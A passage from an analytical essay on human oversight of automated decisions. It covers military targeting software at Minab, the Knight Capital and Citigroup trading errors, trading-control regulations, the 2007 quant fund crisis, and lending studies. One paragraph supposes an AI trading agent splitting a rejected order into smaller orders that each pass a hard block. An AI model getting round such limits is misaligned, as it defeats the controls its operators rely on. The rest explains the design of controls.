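| 30 minutes on the file | 500 | 12 | 0 |
| 30 minutes on the file, 5 minutes on a current outside source | 583 | 12 | 4 |

The two zeros follow from the example's assumption that nothing in an outdated file hints at a change, so rereading the file cannot reveal one. A person who studies such a file carefully for half an hour and then approves the target has confirmed only that the machine read the file correctly. The extra five minutes help because the reviewer spends them checking evidence that is independent of the database, such as a new satellite image, a map listing or a school's website. Raw sensor data helped NORAD's officers in a similar way in 1979 and 1980.

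Minab only partly fits this example. The New York Times, as cited by The Decoder, reported that the images were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019, when the fence and football pitch were already there. A reviewer who looked closely at an image from that year without knowing the label might have recognised a school. The label may have discouraged a closer look, since people who expect a naval facility can easily mistake a walled yard for part of one. Extra time might have helped a little, but several reviews over the years had already failed to correct the entry.

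Those repeated reviews relied on the same source, a common weakness of layered checks, so one wrong database entry could get past an analyst, a lawyer, a targeting officer and a commander.

### What the military changed

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a Bloomberg report from September, the software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is being used for military or civilian purposes. The military has added more publicly available information to the process and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself.

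Adding public information seems the most important of these changes, because it gives the check a source other than the old database. Flags could also help reviewers focus on the targets more likely to be wrong. Suppose that 1 per cent of 1,000 targets are wrong, and that Maven flags 80 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the right ones. It would then raise 107 flags, eight of them correct. Reviewing each flagged target for 30 minutes would take about 54 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 1,000.

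The danger is that approvers may now check the other 893 targets less carefully because the software did not flag them, and two of those targets are wrong. Some staff apparently relied on Maven in this way before it could do the job. The temptation will be stronger now that it can do part of the job, and approvers need to know roughly how many bad targets it fails to flag.

Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If an analyst accepts a flag and removes a target from the list, someone must also update the original entry, or a planner using another system may find the same wrong label. Better error-detection software will not fix this weakness, which was behind the lost note of 2019.

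Software can also add new errors to the record. In September 2026 CNN described a false AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship, which people caught late. The false information at Minab, by contrast, was old and came from people. A new AI-assisted report can look like independent confirmation, so approvers need to know where each piece of evidence came from and whether two reports that agree have the same origin.

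Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told Newsweek's O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can speed up such errors. He also said that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them. Checking results would also give approvers the feedback they need to develop a reliable intuition for bad targets.

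### Evidence from Somalia

A single disaster cannot show whether target-recommending software makes civilian harm more or less common. Shabibi's study, which Airwars published with The Intercept on 18 November 2026, examines this question in Somalia. American special forces there received Maven in December 2017, and its models had been trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Shabibi found that civilian harm increased after Maven arrived, and found no evidence that the software had reduced it.

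The result counts against confident claims that AI makes strikes more precise, but it is weak evidence that Maven caused the increase. The number of American strikes that used Maven's algorithms is still secret, so outsiders cannot compare strikes planned with and without it. The Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, and looser rules could increase civilian harm even without new software. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars, so it is a poor guide to the same software's effects under stricter supervision.

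A stronger study would need records showing, for each strike, whether Maven recommended the target, how long the approver spent on it, which sources they consulted, and who died. It would also need records of the targets that approvers rejected, because without them nobody can tell how often human review prevented a mistake.

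## Trading algorithms at Knight Capital and Citigroup

People who supervise trading software often have no time to review each order, because a program may send thousands before anyone reads the first. On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million when faulty software traded for about 45 minutes. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary meant to sell shares worth $58 million and entered an order for $444 billion. The bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest.

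People at both firms had warnings. Knight's staff saw that something was wrong but had no procedure for stopping it. Citigroup's trader could have cancelled the whole order with one click but dismissed the warnings instead.

### Old code on the eighth server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, received "parent" orders from the firm's other systems and sent them to exchanges as one or more "child" orders. For a customer who wanted 10,000 shares, it might send ten orders for 1,000 each. It had to count the shares already bought so that it would stop at 10,000.

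The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the fault back nine years in its settlement with the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The SEC said Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 programmers moved the code that counted completed shares to an earlier point in the router. They did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer tell when an order was complete.

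In July 2012 Knight prepared for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. This was safe only if Knight removed the old Power Peg code from all eight of the router's servers, but a technician missed one. No one else checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

When the programme began on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information did not reach the router.

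Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at roughly 1,500 a second. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks and owing about $3.15 billion of 74 others, which it had sold without owning. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading and the price moved by more than 10 per cent. Knight eventually lost about $10 million for each minute of trading.

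### Ninety-seven unread emails

The first sign of trouble came at 8.01 a.m., when an internal system began sending emails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". The emails concerned separate orders for trading before the market opened. A group of Knight's staff had received 97 of them by the opening at 9.30, but nobody acted on them.

Knight had 89 minutes after the first email to correct the fault before it lost any money. The SEC concluded that monitoring these messages could have prevented the whole event. That is probably right, though it is easier to see in hindsight. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. If similar emails arrived every morning, another 97 may not have looked unusual. The mention of Power Peg, a function Knight had abandoned nine years earlier, was a much better clue than the number of emails, but only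 to someone who remembered what it was.

Once the market opened, senior staff noticed a large volume of positions building up in one account. The account collected positions from several sources, including trades the system could not match to a customer's order, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Their main monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts and did not display the risk limits, so the person watching had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, and gave inaccurate reports that morning.

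The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second, so an automatic control at that limit could have stopped the orders almost at once. The firm knew how to build such a control, since one of its trading groups had some strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded a profit-and-loss limit.

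### Removing the wrong code

Knight had no procedure for when staff should disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. It relied mainly on its technology team to find and repair the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made matters worse for the reasons shown in the table.

| Time | Seven servers | Eighth server |
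|---|---|---|
| Before the update | Old code, with the flag out of use | Old code, with the flag out of use |
| Market opening, 1 August | New code handles flagged orders correctly | Flag activates Power Peg, which sends orders without end |
| After the team removes the new code | Flag activates Power Peg here too | Power Peg continues |

The team restored the old software while customers' orders still carried the flag, so all eight servers now had the combination that had caused the trouble on one. The SEC does not say how much of the loss came after this step.

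The team's guess was reasonable, since an update is the obvious explanation when a system fails on the update's first day, and restoring the previous version is a standard remedy. In Cohen, Freeman and Wolf's terms, the team recognised a familiar pattern and needed to critique it. If the new code was faulty, the seven servers that had it should have malfunctioned, but they were working properly. Comparing the orders leaving each server would have shown this. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and staff had to look for the cause while the firm lost millions of dollars a minute.

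Knight's staff did not need to know the cause of the problem before switching off the router. Suppose a needless ten-minute halt would have cost Knight $1 million in lost business, an invented figure, and ten more minutes of a real fault would have cost $100 million, in line with the average rate of loss. Halting would then have been worthwhile if the chance of a real fault was above about 1 per cent. Anyone watching billions of dollars of unexplained positions appear had reason to put the chance far higher. But staff did not know the rate of loss at the time, and the router carried at least 1 per cent of all US share trading, so switching it off was a serious decision to leave to whoever happened to be there.

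Knight had a smaller failure in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used weekend test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders, or who would stop them.

### A $444 billion basket

Citigroup's error began with a routine hedge. A client wanted to sell futures on a world share index, and the trader planned to offset part of the bank's exposure by selling European shares. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises market conduct, and Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of large financial firms, later fined the subsidiary a total of £61.6 million.

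According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), one of the tools for building stock baskets was unavailable, so the trader typed the order directly into the order system. The trader entered 58 million in the box for index units instead of the box for dollars. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the resulting basket of 349 stocks was worth $444 billion.

The trader did check the total. The field they looked at should have shown the number of units multiplied by the price of the index, but a data feed was down and the system used −1 as the price. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which was just the typed number with a minus sign, and the trader was expecting 58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

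### What the warnings asked of the trader

At 8.56 a.m. a window opened with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that 65 were for hard blocks, which cancel an order and which a trader cannot override. The other 646 were soft warnings, which a trader can dismiss. The window had two buttons, one to cancel everything and one to override the soft warnings. The trader overrode the soft warnings without scrolling down.

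The most important warning, about the total size of the basket, was at the bottom of the list. It would not have helped much anyway, because with the data missing it showed only that the total could not be found.

The next table follows the basket through the bank's systems, using the FCA's figures.

| What happened | Number of stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
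| Hard blocks cancelled | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading algorithm did not accept | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Remained free to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Bank sold before the cancellation | Parts of 283 orders | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks stopped more than half the basket's value, but they applied to each stock separately. They rejected any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, so an order to sell $1.9 billion of a single company's shares could pass. A block on the basket's total value would have cancelled all of it. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had such a block since 2013, but the London desk had none.

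After dismissing the warnings, the trader clicked "OK" on one more window, which showed the number of remaining orders, 291, and their total value, about $196 billion.

The poor arrangement of the warnings does not easily explain this last click. Reading all 711 warnings at two seconds each would take almost 24 minutes, which nobody would spend on a routine hedge. But the final window was short and correctly showed the order's total, which was more than 3,000 times the intended amount. The FCA writes that well-designed pop-ups let traders "pause, reflect and appropriately review" an order. A clearer display would have made the trader more likely to notice the error, but someone who has learned to click through windows may click through a clear one too.

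There is some evidence of such a habit. In November 2020 another order from the same desk went wrong after a trader closed a warning. The trader explained that the warning often appeared because of problems with market data. Three months earlier, the bank's internal auditors had reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders on some equity desks had good reasons for overriding soft warnings.

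A warning that requires an action other than clicking would be harder to dismiss by habit. The system could ask the trader to type the intended value of any basket above $100 million, then compare it with the actual value. On 2 May the trader would have typed $58 million, and the software could have detected the mismatch even if the trader had not. Neither notice reports a test of this idea, and traders might learn to copy the number from the screen.

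### Fourteen minutes of selling

The trader was in the loop until the final click and on the loop afterwards. An algorithm divided each order into small pieces and sold them gradually, in proportion to each stock's usual trading volume. This kept most of the $189 billion out of the market at any moment and gave people some time to intervene.

The desk that normally monitored the bank's own orders was on scheduled leave. At 8.48, six minutes before the trader typed the mistaken order, it had handed its duties to a desk that usually monitored client orders. Within six seconds of the start of trading, the covering desk's screen received 284 alerts, each for an order above $25 million. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the display made it possible to see that they all came from one trader.

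The covering desk did not pass the alerts on. Its staff were busy answering clients' questions about a sudden fall in European share prices. They phoned other trading desks and searched the news for the cause, but did not at first connect the fall to an order on their own system. An index of European shares fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the sale starting.

A separate risk team was watching for disorderly trading, but its software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 9.31, about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the sale. It received no reply and followed up four hours later.

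The trader found the mistake by accident at 9.07, while checking that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. They opened a system that displayed the desk's overall exposure, expecting a positive position of about $1.1 billion, and saw a negative one of $800 million that was growing rapidly. They cancelled the order at 9.10 and 30 seconds, after several attempts, and the bank lost $48 million.

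This check worked because the exposure figure came from another system and did not depend on the missing index price, and because the trader knew what figure to expect. The earlier check had neither advantage. The monitoring staff did not know what the desk had intended to sell, so they would have learned little from a single alert about a $25 million order, but 284 alerts in six seconds should have prompted a phone call.

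The two firms therefore needed different remedies. Knight's senior staff noticed the problem at the opening, so a louder alarm then would have helped little, but a rule for disconnecting the router could have saved most of the money. At Citigroup, an instant way to cancel would have prevented only the last three and a half minutes of a sale that lasted almost 14, because the trader did not realize anything was wrong for the first ten.

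### What each control leaves to people

Brokers and exchanges use several kinds of control to catch mistaken orders. These controls differ in how much judgement they require during an emergency and how much beforehand.

| Control | What it does | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|
| Soft warning | Holds an order until the trader confirms it | Deciding on the spot whether the order is a mistake |
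| Hard block | Rejects an order above a set size or outside a price range | Choosing the level, and authorising exceptions |
| Position or loss limit | Blocks further orders when the total reaches a bound | Deciding how much the firm can afford to lose |
| Throttle | Disables a program after a set number of repeated trades | Finding the cause and deciding whether to restart |
| Kill switch | Cancels all unexecuted orders at once | Noticing the fault, deciding to act, and dealing with trades already made |
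| Circuit breaker | Pauses trading on an exchange after a large price move | Using the pause to find out what happened |

A hard block works without anyone's attention, but it can catch only mistakes larger than any legitimate order. After the incident, Citigroup introduced a $4 billion block on baskets at the London desk and reduced the block on individual stocks from $2 billion to $250 million. These limits would easily have stopped the $444 billion basket. If the trader had instead typed one zero too many, the basket would have been worth $580 million and passed the new basket block, and its individual orders would probably have been small enough to pass as well. The trader would again have depended on a soft warning, set at $100 million. Lowering the basket block to $500 million would catch this error but also interrupt legitimate trades above that size.

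The right threshold can also change. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a stock when its price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. Staff raised this threshold from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it for more than two years. At 15 per cent, the control suspended only eight of the trader's orders. The bank returned the threshold to 5 per cent four days after the incident.

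Controls can fail without anyone noticing. In January 2021, Citigroup's technology staff switched off some checks in its order router that duplicated checks elsewhere. Because of a software bug, this also disabled the control against repeated orders. That May, the router began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single stock, much as Knight's had. The exchange spotted the problem at 2.27 p.m., and Citigroup stopped it by 2.45, after more than a million orders. The bank's monitoring staff had not noticed it because the alert they relied on came from the disabled control. Regularly testing a control with a deliberately bad order, away from the live market, would reveal this kind of failure.

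A kill switch is useful when a fault gets past the other controls, but it cannot undo completed trades. If Knight's positions had grown at a steady pace, stopping after five minutes would have left the firm with about $740 million of unwanted shares and short positions, instead of $6.65 billion. Someone would still have had to decide how to sell the shares and buy back what Knight owed. Deciding to press the switch is easier than deciding to overrule a working investment model, because a firm rarely has a reason to send millions of orders for customers who have already received their shares.

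Circuit breakers at exchanges protect the market more than the firm that made the mistake. American exchanges normally pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. A similar rule for the European index would not have stopped Citigroup's sale, which coincided with a fall of about 4 per cent. It might not have stopped Knight either, because Knight was buying some stocks and selling others in similar amounts, so the effects on an index could largely have cancelled out. Breakers for individual stocks are more likely to catch such errors, but a pause helps only if the firm realises that its own orders caused it.

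### The American and European rules

Knight already had a legal duty to block mistaken orders. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to comply from July 2011. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker, among other things, to have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital threshold, and orders that appear erroneous because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

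Knight formally completed these steps. Its reviewers listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. The certificate did not state that the controls themselves complied, a drafting error the chief executive did not notice. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges without admitting or denying its findings. The SEC (2013) announced that this was the first enforcement action under the rule.

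*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, is the European Union's equivalent, and the UK kept it after leaving the EU. It specifies in more detail than the American rule what people must be able to do in an emergency. A firm must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange. The firm must also have a policy for using the kill function, a plan for managing the positions left over, and a way to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market. Compliance staff must have access to the kill function or be in contact at all times with someone who does.

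Several provisions closely match the failures at Knight. A designated person must review any significant change to live trading systems beforehand. After a set number of repeated trades, a throttle must disable the strategy until a named member of staff turns it back on. A firm may submit an order that its own controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after the risk department has verified it and a designated person has authorised it. These conditions are stricter than those at Citigroup, where the trader could dismiss soft warnings alone.

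RTS 6 also requires real-time monitoring by both the trader in charge and an independent risk function. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the relevant event, including when one of the firm's algorithms triggers an exchange's circuit breaker. The FCA's *Article 12 General monitoring obligations* requires exchanges to monitor members' orders in real time, limit the rate of incoming orders, and generate alerts within five seconds.

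Five seconds is a short time for a person, but a program trading at Knight's average rate can make about 7,400 trades in that time. The limit also covers only the alert. Staff must then respond "in a timely manner" and act "as soon as possible", with no specific deadline. Citigroup's 284 alerts appeared within six seconds of the first orders, but the sale continued for almost 14 minutes. A fixed deadline for the human response would be hard to enforce, since some alerts need a phone call and others an investigation. Firms can still run drills in which they send a simulated runaway order to the monitoring desk and time how long the staff take to stop it.

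### Regulators' findings in 2025 and 2026

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) examined ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, and found that all ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. Many ran these controls on an internal server that blocked any order that broke a limit. Knight's router had lacked protection at roughly this point.

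The weaknesses mostly concerned people and procedures. Some firms had not established who was responsible for particular controls. Some compliance staff did not understand the algorithms well enough to question traders about them, and some firms tested their software against too few market conditions. At some firms, a few people had to investigate many alerts about possible market abuse. The FCA asked two firms for formal assurances of improvement, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

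These results are encouraging about hard blocks but are weaker evidence of how firms would handle emergencies. The FCA relied on the firms' self-assessments, supporting documents, data and meetings, which are reasonable evidence that a firm has a kill function but poor evidence that the person on duty would use it in time. The sample also included no large banks like Citigroup.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) on 26 February 2026. The briefing gives national regulators guidance on controls on orders, governance, testing and the use of outside suppliers, and draws on a joint review of these controls in 2024. Deloitte's *Mind the Gaps* describes that review as a follow-up to the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic countries, presumably the price fall that coincided with Citigroup's sale, which reached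 exchanges in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden.

According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, trading counts as algorithmic if software determines any individual parameter of an order, even when people intervene in the process. The exceptions are software that only routes orders or processes completed trades. If an AI agent chose the price and quantity, the trading would therefore count as algorithmic even if a trader approved each order. A firm could not avoid the rules by putting a person in the loop, which seems wise after the Citigroup case. RTS 6 does exempt software from its testing requirements if the software only recommends trades and people carry them out by non-automated means.

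The American market access rule applies to every order a broker sends to the market, whether it comes from a person, a conventional program or an AI agent. But an agent may make some controls less effective. When a hard block rejects a simple program's order, the program usually stops or sends the same order again. An agent trying to sell a large holding might instead split the rejected order into smaller ones that each pass. A limit on the firm's total exposure would catch this if it could stop orders automatically, which Knight's limit could not.

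## When investors and lenders overrule their models

Investors and lenders often have to decide whether to overrule a model that is working as its designers intended, when the world may have changed since they built it. This is harder than the decision at Knight and Citigroup, where the software sent orders that nobody wanted and anyone who noticed had good reason to stop it. In August 2007, the managers of some very successful computer-driven funds had only days to decide whether markets had changed since their models were built.

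### Five days in August 2007

Quantitative funds, or "quants", use models to pick shares. A market-neutral fund buys the shares its model rates highly and sells short an equal amount of those it rates poorly, so that a general rise or fall in the market should roughly cancel out. Selling short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. The funds' staff were mostly on the loop. *How Market Turmoil Waylaid the 'Quants'* (Patterson and Raghavan, 2007) describes computers doing much of the trading while people monitored the portfolios and stepped in if, say, a program bought too much of one stock.

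In the week of 6 August many of these funds lost more than their managers had thought possible. Funds keep their holdings secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007) reconstructed the week in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* by simulating a simple market-neutral strategy. Each day the strategy buys shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. It makes money if some of the difference reverses. They assumed a fund using this strategy borrowed enough to hold $4 of shares and $4 of short positions for every $1 of its own money.

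| Day | Simulated return | Khandani and Lo's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 August | +2.0% | |
| Tuesday 7 August | −4.6% | One or more large funds sell in a hurry |
| Wednesday 8 August | −11.3% | The selling continues and spreads |
| Thursday 9 August | −11.4% | Other funds cut their positions |
| Friday 10 August | +23.7% | The selling ends and buyers return |

Khandani and Lo suggest that a large investor, perhaps with mortgage losses elsewhere, sold its share portfolio quickly to raise cash. Selling the shares it owned pushed their prices down, and buying back the shares it had sold short pushed those prices up. Funds with similar holdings lost money on both sides. Some then cut their positions by choice, and lenders forced others to, which caused another round of losses. They call these cuts "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous". Kane and Enos, who managed such a portfolio,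 similarly argue in *The Black Swan in Quantitative Equity* (2008) that a cut of 10 per cent is modest for one fund but ruinous when every fund makes it at once.

Khandani and Lo emphasise that this reconstruction relies on indirect evidence. Their second paper with the same main title (2008) used records of individual trades and dated the start of the selling earlier. They found signs of gradual selling throughout July, a 45-minute burst on 1 August and heavier selling on the morning of Monday 6 August. They also concluded that traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell had withdrawn money starting on 8 August, which made prices easier to move.

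### Who cut and who held

The next table adds up the simulated daily returns for a manager who made one decision during the week. It ignores trading costs and compounding.

| Decision | Result for the week |
|---|---|
| Hold everything | −1.7% |
| Halve the positions on Wednesday evening | −7.8% |
| Close everything on Wednesday evening | −14.0% |
| Halve the positions on Thursday evening | −13.6% |
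| Close everything on Thursday evening | −25.4% |

Few managers were free to choose to hold, though holding was clearly best in hindsight. Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund lost almost $1 billion, about a fifth of its value, within days. According to a press account quoted in The Reformed Broker's *The Billion-Dollar Lesson* (2016), its executives were about to start selling when the market rebounded, and the fund more than recovered its losses by the end of the year. If the rebound had come a day or two later, Medallion might have sold at the bottom.

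Goldman Sachs in effect trusted its model's choice of shares but overruled the size of its bets. Its Global Equity Opportunities fund had lost about 30 per cent when, on 13 August 2007, the bank and outside investors put in $3 billion. Goldman Sachs (2007) said that market prices were at a discount "not supported by the fundamentals". But it had also reduced the fund's risk and borrowing, according to Hedgeweek's *Market turmoil leaves hedge funds poised between threat and opportunity*. The fund gained 12 per cent the following week, according to InvestmentNews' *Troubled Goldman fund on upswing* (2007). A fund without a wealthy parent company could not have made the same decision, however good its judgement.

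At Morgan Stanley, Peter Muller's quantitative group lost about $500 million between late July and 9 August and later recovered part of it. Patterson and Raghavan report that Muller had heard rumours that unknown investors were trading giant positions similar to the group's own. The rumours were unconfirmed, but a model trained on prices and company accounts did not have this information.

### Why prices did not identify the cause

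A manager looking at the losses on Wednesday evening had two main explanations for them. The model might have stopped working, perhaps because the economic patterns behind it had changed, or it might still be sound while other funds with the same shares were being forced to sell. Either way, the shares the fund owned would fall and those it had shorted would rise. If the losses were equally likely under both explanations, they gave the manager no reason to favour either.

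Prices should recover after a forced sale but not after a lasting change. Khandani and Lo's final piece of evidence for a forced sale was Friday's rebound, which came too late for managers who had already sold to use it.

Some useful evidence was available earlier. The broad American market rose on both Tuesday and Wednesday, so bad economic news was an unlikely cause. Strategies that normally had little to do with each other also began to lose money together. Kane and Enos found that the correlation between their portfolio and a simulated short-term strategy rose from 18 per cent before August to 84 per cent during the month. Several unrelated strategies are unlikely to fail on the same day unless the same investors are selling assets that those strategies hold in common.

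The investment firm AQR, which lost heavily in August 2007, later tried to build warning tools on this idea. One checks whether cheap shares and recently rising shares, which usually move in opposite directions, are moving together. AQR's *The August of our Discontent* (2017) reports that such tools are better at identifying a sell-off in progress than at predicting one, but are "still not so great" and depend too heavily on the single example of 2007.

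Even with a correct diagnosis, the right decision depended on how much harm further losses would do to the fund. Suppose that on Thursday evening a manager expected to lose another 11 per cent if the selling continued and gain 24 per cent if it stopped. Under the override rule, the manager should close the positions only if the chance of further selling was above 24/35, or about 69 per cent. But if another bad day would let lenders shut the fund, the manager might count that loss as 100 instead of 11, and the threshold would fall to 24/124, or about 19 per cent. If two managers both put the chance at 40 per cent, the one facing a shutdown could therefore be right to close the positions and the other right to keep them.

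A kill switch would also have been less useful than at Knight, because a fund that wanted to reduce its positions had to send more orders, at bad prices. It could have frozen its portfolio by stopping the model's trades, but it would still have borne the losses on what it held.

### Signs that a model is ageing

In August 2007, the risk models failed most clearly. Until 7 August, the daily returns of Kane and Enos's portfolio had a standard deviation of 0.23 per cent. The portfolio then lost 4 per cent, more than 17 standard deviations, on each of two consecutive days. If the risk estimate had been right, nobody should ever have seen even one such day. Khandani and Lo argue that the estimates left out the danger the funds posed to each other. The effect of a forced sale cannot be estimated from returns in a period without one.

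There was also longer-term evidence that the share-picking models were becoming less effective. Khandani and Lo's simulated strategy earned an average of 0.57 per cent a day before borrowing in 1998 but only 0.13 per cent in 2007, as investors put more money into the same opportunities. To match its 1998 returns in 2007, a fund would have had to increase its total positions from twice its capital to almost nine times. Khandani and Lo write that managers typically responded to falling returns by borrowing more.

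A supervisor who wants to know whether a model is out of date can learn more from nine years of falling returns than from three days of large losses. Years of decline also leave time to reduce positions gradually, before others rush to sell. But people find it harder to act on a slow decline, because they don't have to decide on any particular day.

### An adjustable credit line

Lenders make thousands of smaller decisions and soon find out how many were right, so their discretion is easier to test. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) describes a randomised experiment with 428 companies that let business customers pay later. The companies subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit line. The average company had over 7,000 customers and relied heavily on these scores, and many had internal rules that discouraged staff from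 departing from them. Staff were in the loop because they decided how much credit to give.

On 30 November 2018, the service gave a random half of the companies a slider that could raise or lower each recommended credit line. It asked these companies to use the slider to incorporate their expertise and private information. Neither group knew it was part of an experiment.

Companies with the slider increased their departures from the model by 18 per cent more than the others. They moved credit between customers, making many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, but did not lend more in total. Over the next two months, their reduction in late payments was 13 per cent larger than the control group's. Their customers' credit scores from an outside agency, on a scale of 0 to 100, improved by two to three points more than those of the control group's customers.

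The improvement came almost entirely from private firms with no social media accounts, about which the model had little data. The slider made no measurable difference for public companies or for private firms with accounts. Payment worsened among customers that many lenders were competing for.

The companies with the slider may have deliberately accepted slower payment to win business, as they also had a 68 per cent larger increase in sales orders. The model was trained to predict late payment and did not factor in future sales. But the order figures covered each lender's customers as a whole, so the researchers could not check whether the extra orders came from the customers who paid late.

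The random assignment makes this unusually good evidence that discretion can help. But the study covered only two months, the researchers did not register their subgroups in advance, and they had to infer the slider movements from the amounts lent because Credit2B did not save the movements. One of the researchers also sat on the service's advisory board. The boundary between customers the model could and could not assess dates from 2018, and software that can read emails and sales notes would probably need less help with obscure firms today.

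### Loan officers since the arrival of better AI

Recent research from China still finds a role for information the model lacks. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a lender to small businesses in Zhejiang province. According to their slides, *The value of Man in AI and Man*, the lender's officers made decisions without AI from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The lender then brought officers back to make decisions with the AI's recommendations in front of them.

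The officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they used more soft information, meaning facts that are hard to put into a database. A discussant's slides, also titled *The value of Man in AI and Man*, list examples such as family support and a borrower's explanation of a lawsuit. The officers added less where their own interests differed from the lender's. The company's decision to bring them back suggests that it found them useful. But comparing profits across the three periods would not isolate the officers' contribution, because economic conditions also differed.

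How loan officers use the AI may also matter. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) reports that in a field experiment by Tian Lu and colleagues, encouraging officers to question the AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically made their decisions more accurate and fairer. Such questioning is the critiquing step of Cohen, Freeman and Wolf's model, applied to a machine's recommendation.

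By contrast, *Rise of the Machines* reports that in a randomised experiment in car lending, loans approved by an algorithm earned 10.2 per cent more profit than those approved by people and had a 6.8 per cent lower default rate. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse than the algorithm on risky and complicated ones, where one might expect human judgement to be most valuable.

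Incentives may explain part of the conflict. In car lending, the algorithm's advantage was larger at thresholds where underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's, which matches the finding from Zhejiang. Difficult cases give officers more chance to apply useful private knowledge, but they also make it easier for an officer who wants to complete a sale to justify a bad loan. A lender could look for this difference in its own records by comparing the results of overrides that cite a specific fact with those that cite only general confidence in the borrower.

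### Analysts as a source of information

Share analysts have a similar advantage over machines. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built an AI analyst and compared its forecasts with human analysts' forecasts. The AI did better when there was a great deal of public information, but the human analysts did better when a forecast required knowledge of how a company or industry works. This was the case, for example, when a company was in financial distress or its value lay in intangible assets such as patents and brands. The AI's lead shrank once analysts gained access to new kinds of data, if their employers had invested in AI.

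Combining analysts and AI did better still. *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023), the researchers' summary in IR Impact, reports that the combined model beat 57.8 per cent of the analysts' forecasts, so the analysts were still more accurate about two times in five. The combined model also beat the AI alone in most years, and Cao and colleagues found that it substantially reduced extreme errors. Combining them plausibly helps because people and machines tend to make their worst mistakes in different situations. An analyst may miss a detail in a long filing, while a model may not recognise that a company is about to lose its main customer.

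In this study, however, the researchers gave the analysts' forecasts to the model as extra data and the model produced the final number, so nobody overruled it. The model could learn from past results how much weight to give the analysts in each situation. This is good evidence that analysts know something useful, but not that they know when to overrule a model. A firm might get more from its experts by recording their opinions as an input to the model than by letting them veto its output.

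These results also predate current language models, which can read long filings and industry reports, so an analyst's background knowledge may now be worth adding for fewer companies.

### Funds run by people and funds run by rules

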